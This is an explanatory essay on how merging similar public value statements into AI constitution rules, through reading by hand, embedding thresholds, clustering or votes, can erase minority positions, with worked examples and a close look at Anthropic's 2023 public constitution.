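# How merging near-duplicate value statements erases minority positions in AI rule sets

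## How public statements become AI rules and why similar ones are merged

In AI development, a constitution is a written set of rules for training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each rule is a sentence or two of ordinary English, such as an instruction to prefer the less harmful of two answers. The company that builds the model usually writes the constitution, but since 2023 a few groups of researchers have instead asked members of the public how an AI should behave and built the rules from their replies.

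The replies come as short statements, and many people write nearly the same one. A thousand contributors can produce a thousand statements, too many for a rule set, so the researchers merge them, replacing several statements with one. They may keep one of the originals, join them or write a new sentence. Merging keeps the set short, but it can also erase a minority position, a view that only a small share of the contributors hold. This can happen when the statement of that view looks so much like a more popular statement that a person or program treats the two as one. Nobody seems to have measured directly how often this happens in AI rule sets. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as summarising public comments, and from the records that a few projects have published of their own merging.

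### How developers train a model with a constitution

The method comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The usual approach at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had crowdworkers compare pairs of answers tens of thousands of times and trained the model towards the answers they preferred. Bai and colleagues objected that nobody can read that many labels and work out what they mean as a whole, so they replaced the labels with a short list of written rules.

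Training runs in two stages. In the first, the model answers a prompt that somebody wrote to provoke a harmful reply. A program draws one of 16 rules at random, and the model uses that rule to criticise and rewrite its answer. This happens four times per prompt, with a fresh draw each time. The developers then train a model on the rewrites.

In the second stage, the model produces two answers to the same prompt. Another model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, one rule drawn from a second list of 16, and the two answers, marked A and B. The developers record the probability it assigns to each letter, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, as the pair's label in the training data. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and used them to train a preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts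 the chatbot to give answers that score well, so in this stage the rules affect the chatbot only through the feedback model's labels.

The random draw is the detail that matters for merging. With 16 rules, each one decides about a sixteenth of the comparisons, or roughly 11,400 of them. So a rule's share of the list is also, to a first approximation, its share of the training signal. (Only to a first approximation. One of the 16 favours the more "family-friendly" answer, and for a pair in which neither answer would trouble a child, that rule presumably yields probabilities near even and teaches the preference model little.)

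Some constitutions no longer work this way. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its "list of standalone principles" with a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants, and Claude now uses that document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. A prompt in *Reflect* (2026), a method for keeping a model to a constitution, gives the model the whole list and instructs it to obey every rule. The arithmetic of random draws therefore applies to the 2022 method and the projects that still follow it. One-sentence rules are still common in research. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) has a language model write rules of at most 20 words that must start with "Select the response that...".

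### From statements to rules

Written rules made public input practical because a crowd can debate a list of sentences but not tens of thousands of labels. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point about democratic deliberation in general, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gave much the same reason for choosing Anthropic's method for the public constitution the two organisations built in 2023.

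Getting from the crowd to the list takes up to eight steps:

1. Collect: contributors write statements about how the AI should behave, or researchers extract such statements from longer survey answers.
2. Moderate: staff take out spam, abuse, and requests that training cannot meet.
3. Vote: contributors mark one another's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass".
4. Judge similarity: someone, or some program, decides which statements are near-duplicates, that is, which ones say the same thing in different words.
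5. Merge: one sentence takes the place of each set of near-duplicates.
6. Select: the researchers choose which sentences go into the final set.
7. Reword: "AI should be respectful" becomes "Choose the response that is most respectful".
8. Train.

Projects skip some of these steps or change their order. For the 2023 constitution, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) selected statements by participants' votes, then merged similar ones, and reworded them last. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) reworded statements first, then merged them, then selected among them without a vote. It warns that its selection scores apply to rules that people "have never actually seen", and says developers should take the resulting rules back to those people before training on them. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people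 ranked ready-made answers and explained their choices instead of submitting the usual value statements, and the company used their responses to infer changes to its own rule document. It concentrated on preferences that participants shared and did not check the final proposals with them.

What a vote shows depends on whether contributors vote before or after similar statements are merged. If they vote before, their votes apply to the original wordings, and nobody has approved the merged one. If they vote after, they can reject the merged wording but can't choose between it and the original statements.

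People can judge similarity by reading, and they do so for a few hundred statements. For input from "potentially millions of stakeholders", the scale Bell and colleagues have in mind, they need a program. But when OpenAI compared manual and automated ways of drawing proposals from its participants' replies, a researcher caught a point about indirect suicidal intent that the automated method missed, though the company also concluded that reading by hand won't scale.

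A program needs some way to tell that two sentences are close in meaning even when they share few words. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A model that has learned from large amounts of writing turns each statement into such a list, and statements about similar things get similar lists. Picture each list as an arrow. The program measures how close two arrows *a* and *b* are by their cosine similarity:

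cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the denominator is the product of the two lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings are long lists of numbers, but two made-up numbers per statement are enough to show the calculation. If "be careful with medical advice" is (4, 3) and "never give medical advice" is (3, 4), their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If "be friendly" is (−3, 4), its similarity to the first statement is 0.

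A cluster is a set of statements that lie close together by a measure like this one. Whoever runs the clustering program sets either how close statements must be to share a cluster or how many clusters there should be. Bell and colleagues point out that the number of clusters is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how many distinct ideas the public has sent in. Too many clusters leave repeats in place, and too few group unrelated ideas together. Bell and colleagues use clusters both to remove repeats and to find the themes that many people raised. These two uses can conflict, because people who raise the same theme may disagree about it.

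### The case for merging

If a list has ten rules and four of them restate helpfulness in different words, drawing rules at random means helpfulness is used in 40 per cent of comparisons and each of the other six ideas in 10 per cent. Merging the four into one leaves seven rules, each used in about 14 per cent of comparisons. In general, merging an idea's *k* restatements in a list of *n* rules changes its share from *k*/*n* to 1/(*n* − *k* + 1). In a training run the size of the 2022 one, helpfulness would fall from about 73,000 comparisons to about 26,000, and every other idea would rise from about 18,000 to the same number.

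The best argument for merging, for anyone worried about minorities, is that it helps the rules that appeared only once. Without merging, a statement that one contributor thought of has to compete with forty paraphrases of a common idea.

Raw repetition is a poor way to decide how much weight an idea gets, even if popular ideas perhaps deserve more. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements to avoid "arbitrarily upweighting" an idea, because people often submit a statement without having seen all the earlier ones. People are also likely to repeat the ideas that come to mind most easily. Far more people think of "be helpful" than of access for disabled users, even if most would agree with the latter on sight. A campaign group could also easily ask its members to paste in the same sentence, and without merging, every copy would have its own chance in the draw.

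Repeated statements also take votes away from less common ones. In the 2023 exercise, 1,002 people cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, an average of about 38 votes per person and 139 per statement. If an idea appears in five versions, a person who agrees with it may see only one of them, so support for the idea is split across five separate scores that each look small.

Length also matters to readers. A constitution exists so that people can read it and argue with it, and a thousand overlapping sentences make that hard. Bai and colleagues saw the same problem, on a larger scale, in tens of thousands of labels.

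The argument that training needs a short list is weaker. Bai and colleagues called many of their 16 rules "quite similar" and kept them anyway. Changing the number of rules had no significant effect on their harmlessness scores, and drawing from all 16 gave a more robust preference model than using the same rule throughout. This is weak evidence about lists of several hundred rules. But according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the document that Anthropic now trains on is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). That is enough for 1,400 one-sentence rules of 25 tokens each. The comparison is loose because the document is continuous prose, but it suggests that readers and voters now limit the length of a rule set more than training does.

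### What merging can lose

Repetition is also evidence when people write independently of one another, though the argument about weights treats it as noise. Suppose 200 of 1,000 contributors write, unprompted, that an AI should admit when it is unsure. This suggests the idea matters to them, and in one respect it is better evidence than a vote, because a voter only has to agree with a sentence someone else wrote. After merging, the idea takes up one line, the same as an idea from a single person.

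Merging can also hurt minorities. If forty people in a thousand each ask for the same exception, their requests become a single entry on the merged list, as if only one person had asked. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the counts and using them, or the votes, as weights in the draw. Huang and colleagues mention this option but did not use it.

An invented example shows the other losses. A hundred people send in statements about medical questions. Sixty write "be careful with medical advice", 25 write "never give medical advice", and 15 write "give medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor". The three statements share a topic and several words, and someone merges them into "be careful with medical advice". That wording is the natural choice because it is the most popular of the three and also the vaguest, so people who wrote either of the others could hardly call it false.

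Suppose a user writes that the nearest clinic is a day's drive away and asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take. Answer A declines and recommends a doctor. Answer B gives the standard dose and the signs of an overdose. Under "never give medical advice" the feedback model should favour A, and under the statement about people who cannot see a doctor it should favour B. Under the merged rule, "be careful with medical advice", either choice is defensible, so the result depends on what the feedback model had already learned about being careful rather than on what the contributors said. A vaguer rule would gain more agreement but decide fewer cases. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) experimented with a single rule, roughly "do what's best for humanity". All hundred contributors could accept that rule and still disagree about how to answer the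 paracetamol question.

Keeping all three statements isn't obviously better, because the draws would then push some of these pairs towards A and others towards B, and the preference model would learn a blend that nobody asked for. Huang and colleagues concede that they left trade-offs between conflicting rules to the model, and write that choosing between such rules will need much more human input. Somebody has to settle a conflict like this one, and the objection to the merge is that it does so while hiding that there was a conflict.

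The merge does four kinds of damage, and a check that catches one of them can easily miss the rest.

Merging removes the statement "Never give medical advice" and leaves no counterpart in the final set, so no rule drawn during training will ever call for a flat refusal. The 25 people who wrote the statement might have lost a vote on the question, but no vote took place, and the records list their statement as a duplicate.

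Merging drops the condition "to people who cannot see a doctor", which is what the 15 people added to the discussion. Without it, only the topic of their statement remains. Rules that a model can apply often depend on conditions and exceptions. Anthropic's earlier list had a rule against offering medical advice, with an exception for general questions about biology and medicine. When a rule gives wrong judgements, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* has a language model repair it by adding conditions and exceptions. The dropped condition would fit within that paper's 20-word limit, since "Select the response that is careful with medical advice but gives it to people who cannot see a doctor" is 19 words.

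Merging counts people as supporters of wording they reject. If the researchers add up everyone whose statement went into the merge, "be careful with medical advice" has 100 supporters out of 100. Yet 25 of them wanted no medical advice at all and would presumably vote against a rule that allows some, and several of the 15 who complained about refusals may read "be careful" as an instruction to refuse. For these people, merging is worse than having their statements removed, because they are counted in support of a position they oppose, and a view that 60 per cent expressed is recorded as unanimous.

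Merging similar statements loses the number of people who made each one unless the researchers record it. Without those counts, a later reader sees one line about medical advice and cannot tell a split of 60, 25 and 15 people from one of 98, 1 and 1. This can happen even when the statements are merged correctly. The 60 people on the careful side would have used a dozen different phrasings, which are rightly treated as one statement, but the merged statement doesn't show how many people made it.

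## Deciding that two statements say the same thing

All of these losses begin with a judgement that two statements are near-duplicates. Researchers, a platform's moderators or the contributors can make this judgement by reading the statements. A program can make it from embeddings, a language model's answers or the way people voted. These methods differ in cost and in which statements they merge by mistake.

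### What "the same" could mean

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes a common scale from 0 to 1 for rating how close two sentences are in meaning. At 0.8 the sentences are mostly equivalent and differ in unimportant details. At 0.6 they are roughly equivalent, but some important information differs or is missing. The scale can't settle which details are important when people disagree. A researcher who is collecting themes sees the words "to people who cannot see a doctor" as an unimportant detail, but the 15 people who wrote them in the earlier example see them as the point of the statement.

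Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wrote a stricter test. They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should answer three divisive questions, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot turned what a participant told it into a values card, which has a title and a short list of things ChatGPT should pay attention to. From the cards they built a moral graph, a map of which values participants consider wiser than others in a given situation, and for that each value should appear only once. Two cards count as one value if all of the following hold:

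- Someone who follows one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone who follows the other.
- A person who wrote one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The writers would put any remaining difference down to an oversight and agree to correct both cards.

"Be careful with medical advice" and "never give medical advice" fail every condition. An assistant that follows the first would sometimes answer the paracetamol question, and the people who want no advice at all would not feel that "be careful" covers their view. One statement is also vaguer than the other, and the difference is deliberate. The second condition, that people feel the statement covers their view, probably protects minorities most, provided that it has to hold for the writers of both cards, because a vague majority statement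 can absorb almost anything if researchers ask only the majority whether it fits.

### Judging by reading

When there are only a few hundred statements, the people who run a project can read them all, as three researchers did when they merged statements by consensus for Anthropic's 2023 public constitution. Readers notice negations, conditions and irony. But a list of *n* statements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 37,675 for the 275 statements in that project's vote. Nobody compares that many one by one, so people sort the statements into piles. Once a pile has a name such as "medical advice", they can easily check the next statement against the name and forget the statements already in the pile.

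A platform moderator reviews new statements one at a time and decides whether to publish each one or reject it as a repeat. This takes little effort, but it favours whoever wrote first. A later statement that adds a condition to an earlier one can look like a repeat to a hurried moderator. If the moderator rejects it, other participants never see it, so there are no votes on it that could reveal the mistake.

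There is little evidence on how far readers agree about whether two statements say the same thing. In *Measuring Similarity of Opinion-bearing Sentences*, Tay, Zhang and colleagues collected crowdworkers' judgements on pairs of opinion sentences, with online reviews in mind, and found that the workers tend to agree on whether two sentences are similar. This is mildly reassuring, but reviews are probably an easier case than statements about how an AI should behave. Agreement among readers also does not show that they have understood the writer. Readers who share the majority's idea of what counts as a detail will agree with one another and drop the same condition.

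Readers also change their minds when they see how other people or a program grouped the statements. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), one annotator and four language models labelled 40 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. After seeing the models' labels, the annotator changed their own labels for 21 of the comments. One commenter supported the rule because millions of families lack the money and access to eat healthily. The annotator first labelled this "Proposal improves health of less-affluent people", then widened the label to "Proposal improves population health outcomes" because a quotation one model had picked out made the first version seem too narrow. The second label no longer mentions the families with little money whom the commenter had written about.

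### Setting a similarity threshold

With embeddings, a program can quickly compare every pair in a long list of statements and treat pairs whose cosine similarity is above some threshold as near-duplicates. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, estimated how much time this saves. For 1,000 sentences, a model that reads two sentences at a time has to process 499,500 pairs, which would take about four and a half hours at 32 milliseconds each. Embeddings need 1,000 runs of the model and then a quick calculation per pair, which together take less than five minutes. Newer hardware shortens both times, but the time for reading pairs still grows with the square of the number of statements.

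The right similarity threshold for merging statements depends on the embedding model. Cao found that most models gave sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly unrelated cosine similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, while one family of models gave them similarities between 0.6 and 1. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore merge unrelated statements with one model and miss real repeats with another.

Chausson and Ross (2026), in *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale*, used human judgments to set the similarity thresholds above which two claims count as equivalent. They first used a language model to extract short claims, such as "the media is biased", from tweets about the 2020 US election and the 2022 football World Cup. This produced 15,871 election claims and 3,693 World Cup claims, with many repeats. They then searched for the thresholds using a method called probabilistic bisection. An annotator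 sees a pair of claims whose similarity is close to the current best estimate of the threshold and marks the two as equivalent or not. A "yes" suggests that the threshold is lower and a "no" that it is higher, so the next pair comes from that side. The method allows for wrong answers, so one mistake does not ruin the search.

Chausson and Ross used 197 of these same-or-different judgements to set six thresholds, one for each of three online communities in each collection of tweets, so each threshold rests on about 33 answers. Almost any project could collect so few answers, but those few dozen determined how thousands of claims were grouped.

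Clustering at these thresholds produced 9,332 clusters for the election and 2,956 for the World Cup. Chausson and Ross set aside every cluster with fewer than five supporting tweets and reviewed the rest by hand, moving misplaced claims, splitting overly broad clusters and merging repeats the program had missed. They ended with 594 election claims and 237 World Cup claims.

The five-tweet cut removed 89 per cent of the election clusters and 85 per cent of the World Cup ones. This suits a catalogue of recurring claims. In a rule set, a similar cut could remove most minority positions before anyone reviewed them, and a strict threshold for merging would increase the loss. If eight people express a rare view in four different ways, the program may leave four clusters of two people each. All four would fail a cut that the view would have passed as one cluster. Merging too little can therefore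 also erase a minority position when a later step removes small clusters.

The claims had also lost some content before they were compared. Chausson and Ross instructed their language model to write single-clause claims without any "how" or "why", so an accusation of stealing the election through mail-in ballot fraud became an accusation of stealing the election. Short, uniform claims are easier to match, but the same instruction applied to statements about AI would probably delete the condition about people who cannot see a doctor, and changing the threshold could not restore it. Chausson and Ross warn that the language model may miss or oversimplify claims that go against a dominant narrative, and they advise researchers who study minority viewpoints to take explicit precautions.

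### Opposite statements that look like repeats

A threshold works only if statements that mean the same thing score higher than statements that don't. Negation often breaks this because the numerator of the cosine formula is a sum, and each position in the embedding adds only a small amount to it. Suppose an embedding has three numbers. The first two reflect topic and wording, and the third reflects stance, or whether the statement is for or against something. The numbers below are invented.

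| Statement | Embedding | Similarity to the first statement | Same, with the stance number multiplied by 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Give medical advice" | (8, 4, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| "Answer people's health questions" | (4, 8, 1) | 65/81 = 0.80 | 128/144 = 0.89 |
| "Do not give medical advice" | (8, 4, −1) | 79/81 = 0.98 | 16/144 = 0.11 |

In the third column, the opposite statement scores far higher than the paraphrase. Reversing the stance lowers the numerator only from 81 to 79, because nearly all of the total comes from topic and wording. Any threshold low enough to merge the paraphrase also merges the opposite, so more human judgements about where to set the threshold would not help.

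Embedding models often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. Cao took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether the first sentence's embedding lay closer to its negation or to the other sentence. People had rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 for similarity. For this pair, eight of nine models placed the negation closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie.

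Across all the close paraphrases, the newer models ranked the paraphrase above the negation about 77 per cent of the time. For looser pairs, which people had rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation ranked higher slightly more than half the time. The looser pairs are perhaps the better guide here, since strangers who hold the same view rarely write close paraphrases of each other. The model Chausson and Ross used for their claims, all-mpnet-base-v2, ranked the close paraphrase above the negation 71 per cent of the time. On a harder test that combines negation with antonyms, as in "not guilty" and "innocent", it picked the right answer out of three 31 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The best model in that test reached 82 per cent.

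Ghafouri and colleagues found the same weakness in arguments written by people. They took debates from Kialo, a website where users post arguments for and against a claim, and compared the similarity scores of agreeing pairs with those of opposing pairs. With all-mpnet-base-v2, the two sets of scores were almost indistinguishable. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them was 0.004, where 0 means the distributions are identical.

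They then retrained the model, partly on sets of three: a claim, an argument for it (pro) and an argument against it (con). For each set, training tries to reduce

max(*D*(claim, pro) − *D*(claim, con) + margin, 0)

where *D* is the distance between two embeddings. This reaches zero once the opposing argument is farther from the claim than the supporting one by at least the margin. On debates that the model had not seen in training, the gap rose from 0.004 to 0.44. The model's agreement with human ratings of ordinary similarity fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Retraining all of the model's weights, instead of a small added part, widened the gap to 0.71 but cut that agreement to 0.63.

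When the original model searched tweets by members of the US Congress, its closest matches for "Abortion is healthcare" included several tweets insisting that it is not. Ghafouri and colleagues used party as a rough guide to stance and found that the share of matches on the same side as the query rose from 76 to 91 per cent after retraining, but the number of matches fell from 129 to 47.

This retraining would help keep opposing statements apart, but it may create a new problem for rule sets. In the training data, two arguments against the same claim count as agreeing even if their reasons are unrelated. A model that learns to group such arguments could also group "give medical advice to anyone who asks" with "give medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor", because both favour giving medical advice. Merging the two would then preserve their shared stance but lose the condition that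 the person cannot see a doctor.

The last column of the table shows the scores after Cao changed the weights in the comparison, without changing the models. A position in the embedding gets more weight if it helped to tell paraphrases from negations in a set of examples. With 200 examples, the newer models' average score on the harder test rose from 59 to 74 per cent. This suggests that embeddings record negation but the ordinary cosine gives it too little weight. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports a similar result in models that match text to images, where adding "not" shifts the text's embedding in a fairly consistent direction but the scoring method does not use that shift.

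Conditions and hedges cause similar problems. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested models that match text to audio and found that their embeddings capture which sounds a sentence mentions better than which ones it negates. If text-only models have the same weakness, they would give similar embeddings to "explain the risks but do not name a dose" and "name a dose but do not explain the risks". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) treats both negation and hedging ("may be" instead of "is") as weak points of embedding models, and retrains the models on examples that a language model wrote.

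Embeddings can still pick up some differences between moral positions. Gubelmann, Hongler and Handschuh (2021), in *Exploring the Promises of Transformer-Based LMs for the Representation of Normative Claims*, collected 40 sentences about just taxation, ten from each of four theories of justice. The sentences share much of their vocabulary, and "tax justice" means something different in each theory. The two best clustering set-ups put 30 and 31 of the sentences in a cluster where their own theory was the largest group, and the other nine or ten among a rival theory's. That is well above chance, but these were the best of 875 set-ups on a very small test. Gubelmann and colleagues also leave open whether the programs picked up shallow cues in the wording.

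### Similarity does not chain

Even with accurate similarity scores for every pair, a program still has to group the statements into clusters. A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, without A resembling C. Suppose "never give medical advice" is represented as (4, 3), "be careful with medical advice" as (5, 0) and "give medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor" as (4, −3). The second statement has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others, but those two have a similarity of only 0.28 to each other.

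Suppose the threshold is 0.7. The simplest program links every pair of statements that scores above it and puts all connected statements in one cluster. All three statements end up in the same cluster because the vague one is linked to both of the others, even though those two conflict. Vague statements are likely to cause this often, since they resemble almost everything on their topic.

Average linkage is a common remedy, and both of the 2026 projects used it. The program starts with each statement in a cluster of its own. It repeatedly joins the two clusters whose members have the highest average similarity, and stops when no average reaches the threshold. Here it might first join "never" to "be careful", at 0.8. The remaining statement then has an average similarity of (0.8 + 0.28)/2 = 0.54 to that cluster, so it stays out. (The two 0.8 scores tie. Had the program joined the other pair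 first, "never" would have stayed out.)

The protection weakens when many people write the vague statement. With five near-identical versions of "be careful" in the cluster and one "never", the remaining statement's average similarity is (5 × 0.8 + 0.28)/6 = 0.71, so it joins the cluster. With 60 versions, as in the earlier example, the average is 0.79, and the conflict barely affects it. Average linkage can therefore hide a disagreement between two smaller groups when a large majority wrote the vague statement. Complete linkage, a stricter rule, uses the least similar pair, which stays at 0.28 however many people wrote the majority statement. However, it leaves more repeats in the list. Removing exact copies before clustering helps a little. None of these protections works if the embedding model gives the two conflicting statements a high similarity, as the negation tests suggest it often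 would.

Najera and colleagues ran into errors in both directions. Their annotator and four language models had produced 150 different labels for the 40 comments, many of them paraphrases. Average linkage with a similarity threshold of 0.6 reduced these to 52 clusters, compared with 66 at 0.7 and 36 at 0.5. The researchers read through the 52 clusters and found related labels that the program had kept apart because they shared few words. For instance, they added "Forces businesses out" to a cluster about the exclusion of convenience stores. Two rounds of merging by hand reduced the number of clusters to 39 and then 34.

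The researchers had to split one cluster, "Food access", because the program had put together "healthy food access", an argument from supporters of the rule, and "reduced food access", an argument from people who feared that shops would stop accepting the benefits. They divided it by stance and left the ambiguous labels in a third, general cluster. A lower threshold would have caught more of the missed paraphrases, but it would also have merged more labels everywhere else, so changing the threshold could not reliably fix both mistakes. The labels were phrases of a few words, and members of the public had not written them. Full sentences give a program more information, so the case shows how the error happens but is weak evidence of how often it would happen with statements about AI.

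### Asking a language model, then the author

A developer can instruct a language model to read two statements together and check for stance and conditions. Najera and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and checked their stance judgements against 150 comments that people had labelled. The models correctly told supporters from opponents between 92.7 and 95.6 per cent of the time on average.

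The four models were much less consistent about which comments belonged together. Given a list of 17 arguments that experts had drawn up, all four chose the same argument for only 30 per cent of the 1,260 comments. Individual models matched the human label 41 to 70 per cent of the time. One-sentence statements should be easier to group, because a long comment can make several arguments and the models had to pick the main one. Even so, a developer who runs only one model can't see where another would have grouped the statements differently.

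Reading every pair is slow, so developers can use embeddings to find candidates and a language model to decide. Klingefjord and colleagues did this and added a third check. They began with an empty pool of cards. After each interview, a program looked for cards in the pool whose embeddings were close to the new one, and a language model applied the four conditions to them. If none matched, the new card joined the pool. Otherwise, the participant saw the existing card instead of their own and rated how well it represented what they cared about.

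When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about these merges afterwards, 95 per cent felt that the merged card represented them well. No other method in this section has a comparable figure from the people whose views could have been lost. The figure may overstate how well the method works, because participants judged the merged card without their own beside it, and a polished card on the right topic is easy to accept. The average could also hide dissatisfaction concentrated in a small group. Five per cent of 500 people is 25, which could be half of a minority of 50.

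One published interview shows how asking participants to check a card can reveal a missing condition that still doesn't get added. A Christian participant received a card asking ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists in theirs. The chatbot replied that the card expressed only the participant's own values, and asked again whether it was accurate. The participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them and closed the interview. The card in the published transcript has no such limit.

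### Letting participants group the statements

Speroni di Fenizio and Velikanov (2016), in *System-Generated Requests for Rewriting Proposals*, argue that participants should group the proposals themselves, as Velikanov had argued in earlier work on online deliberation. They reject software because it would have to recognise what a writer wants as well as what the text is about. They reject outside facilitators because outsiders would often bias the discussion and would be suspected of bias even more often. Since no participant can read thousands of proposals, each has to do a small part of the grouping. Language models now identify stance well, which weakens the objection to software, but the objection to outsiders applies as much to a company's researchers, and arguably to the company's own language model.

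Participants don't sort anything directly in this scheme. They read proposals and mark each one "agree", "disagree" or "don't understand", and a program infers the groups from their answers. For proposals A and B it computes

*W* = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of people who voted for both, divided by the number who voted for at least one. If 60 people vote for A, 50 vote for B and 40 of them vote for both, *W* is 40/70, or 0.57. The simplest version deletes every link below some value and groups what is still connected, so it can chain in the same way as embeddings. The program then ranks proposals by clarity within each group and shows readers the best from every group, including the smallest. Speroni di Fenizio and Velikanov say that this gives minorities a voice.

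Votes separate opposing statements well. Few people vote for both "never give medical advice" and "give medical advice to people who cannot see a doctor", however similar the wording. But a high *W* is poor evidence that two statements mean the same thing. Nearly everyone might vote for "be honest" and "protect children", which would give a *W* close to 1 for two unrelated ideas. Speroni di Fenizio and Velikanov describe the groups as similar or compatible, and compatible statements are not duplicates. Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that votes even show shared values. Two people can approve of "The AI should always do the right thing" and mean different things by it.

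In practice, it is hard to get enough people to vote on both statements in a pair. In the 2023 exercise, each person voted on about 38 of 275 statements. If everyone had voted on that many, chosen at random, about 19 of the 1,002 participants would have seen any given pair. On average, one of those 19 would belong to a 5 per cent minority. With 1,000 statements and the same effort, only one or two people would have seen both. The formula also treats people who never saw B the same as people who saw it and did not vote for it. Two identical statements with universal support would each get about 139 votes, with 19 people voting for both, so *W* would be 19/259, or 0.07. To avoid this, a program would have to count only people who had rated both statements.

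Speroni di Fenizio and Velikanov propose having the system request the missing votes. Someone who has already rated A is the best person to ask about B, since one more answer completes the pair. They recognise that people may find constant requests oppressive and suggest sending them only to participants who say they are ready. If too few respond, the system could block a person's new proposals until they have done their share of rating. That would give the program more data, but people with little free time might find it harder to submit proposals.

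## Merging by hand: Anthropic's 2023 public constitution

The public constitution that Anthropic and CIP built in 2023 is the best-documented case of people merging statements by hand. In the appendix to their paper, Huang and colleagues list the statements they treated as repeats next to the sentences they wrote to replace them, so readers can check each merge. Several merges changed what the contributors had asked for.

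### From 1,127 statements to 75 rules

Huang and colleagues chose 1,002 participants to match the US adult population by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently both read and talked about generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced more spam and off-topic statements. The filter therefore excluded people who knew nothing about the technology before any statements were merged.

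Participants used Polis, an online platform where people add statements and vote on one another's. The researchers started the list with 21 seed statements, seven of them based on the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for Claude. Participants had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which gave them a chance to see whether someone had already made their point. Huang and colleagues found that this helped reduce duplicates.

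Huang and colleagues report that 275 of the 1,127 submitted statements remained after moderation. CIP alone moderated them, removing duplicates, requests that training could not meet, and hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant statements. Removing duplicates made moderation the first round of merging as well. Readers can't check this round because Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 852 removed statements were duplicates or which statement each one repeated.

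(Even the total is a little uncertain. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, but 38,252 votes from 1,002 people make 38. Dividing the votes by 1,127 does give 34, so 1,127 may really be the number of people who voted before the researchers removed invalid participants.)

The researchers then picked the statements with the most agreement across opinion groups (people who voted alike). Three people independently merged similar statements, then settled their differences by consensus. After a final rewording for training, the set had 75 rules.

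Huang and colleagues merged statements partly to keep repeated ideas from gaining extra weight, but they also had practical reasons. Anthropic's own constitution had 58 rules, and they wrote in their October 2023 announcement that they didn't know how training would work with a much longer and more repetitive list. They removed duplicates, then combined similar statements in a second pass. Anthropic's rules were also denser and wordier than the public's statements, and the researchers felt it was safer to stay close to a style that had already worked. The public's short sentences therefore became longer and denser partly for a reason unrelated to what the public meant.

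In the announcement, the researchers concede that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and that they are not sure they made the right trade-off. In the paper, Huang and colleagues list merging among the steps that introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", which are choices that other researchers could reasonably have made differently. Having three people merge the statements independently guards against one person's mistakes but less well against an assumption they all share, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often the three disagreed. In a December 2023 policy memo summarising the project, Huang and colleagues describe the whole process with the word "consolidated", so someone who read only the memo would not learn that anyone had rewritten the statements.

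### What the merge table contains

The published table has 16 rows, one for each theme. A count of its entries gives 72 original statements and 34 resulting ones. Eight of the 34 are original statements that the researchers compared with similar ones and decided to keep separate. The other 26 replaced the remaining 64 originals. The constitution has 75 rules, and the 41 that are not in the table seem to come from statements that nobody considered repeats.

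Every statement in the table had won broad agreement in the vote, and the table doesn't show how many people backed each one. It can therefore show that a merge dropped part of a statement, but not that the missing part was a minority position. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the results by demographic group, for privacy and ethical reasons. The table is best read as evidence that careful readers can lose content when merging statements, even when the statements are popular and nobody wants to suppress anything.

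Some merges lose very little. Three statements concerned people with disabilities. One contributor wanted AI to be adaptable, accessible and flexible to them, another wanted it to be accessible, and a third wanted it to be understanding. The merged sentence keeps all four adjectives and still names the group.

Even this merge reduced the idea's weight, because Huang and colleagues trained their model with the 2022 method, which picks a rule at random for each comparison. The 75 rules came from about 113 statements, the 72 in the table and the 41 that stood alone. Without merging, the three disability statements would have been used in 3 of every 113 comparisons, or 2.7 per cent. After merging, their single rule was used in 1 of every 75, or 1.3 per cent. By contrast, 13 statements about reliability and honesty became eight rules, so their share fell only from 11.5 to 10.7 per cent.

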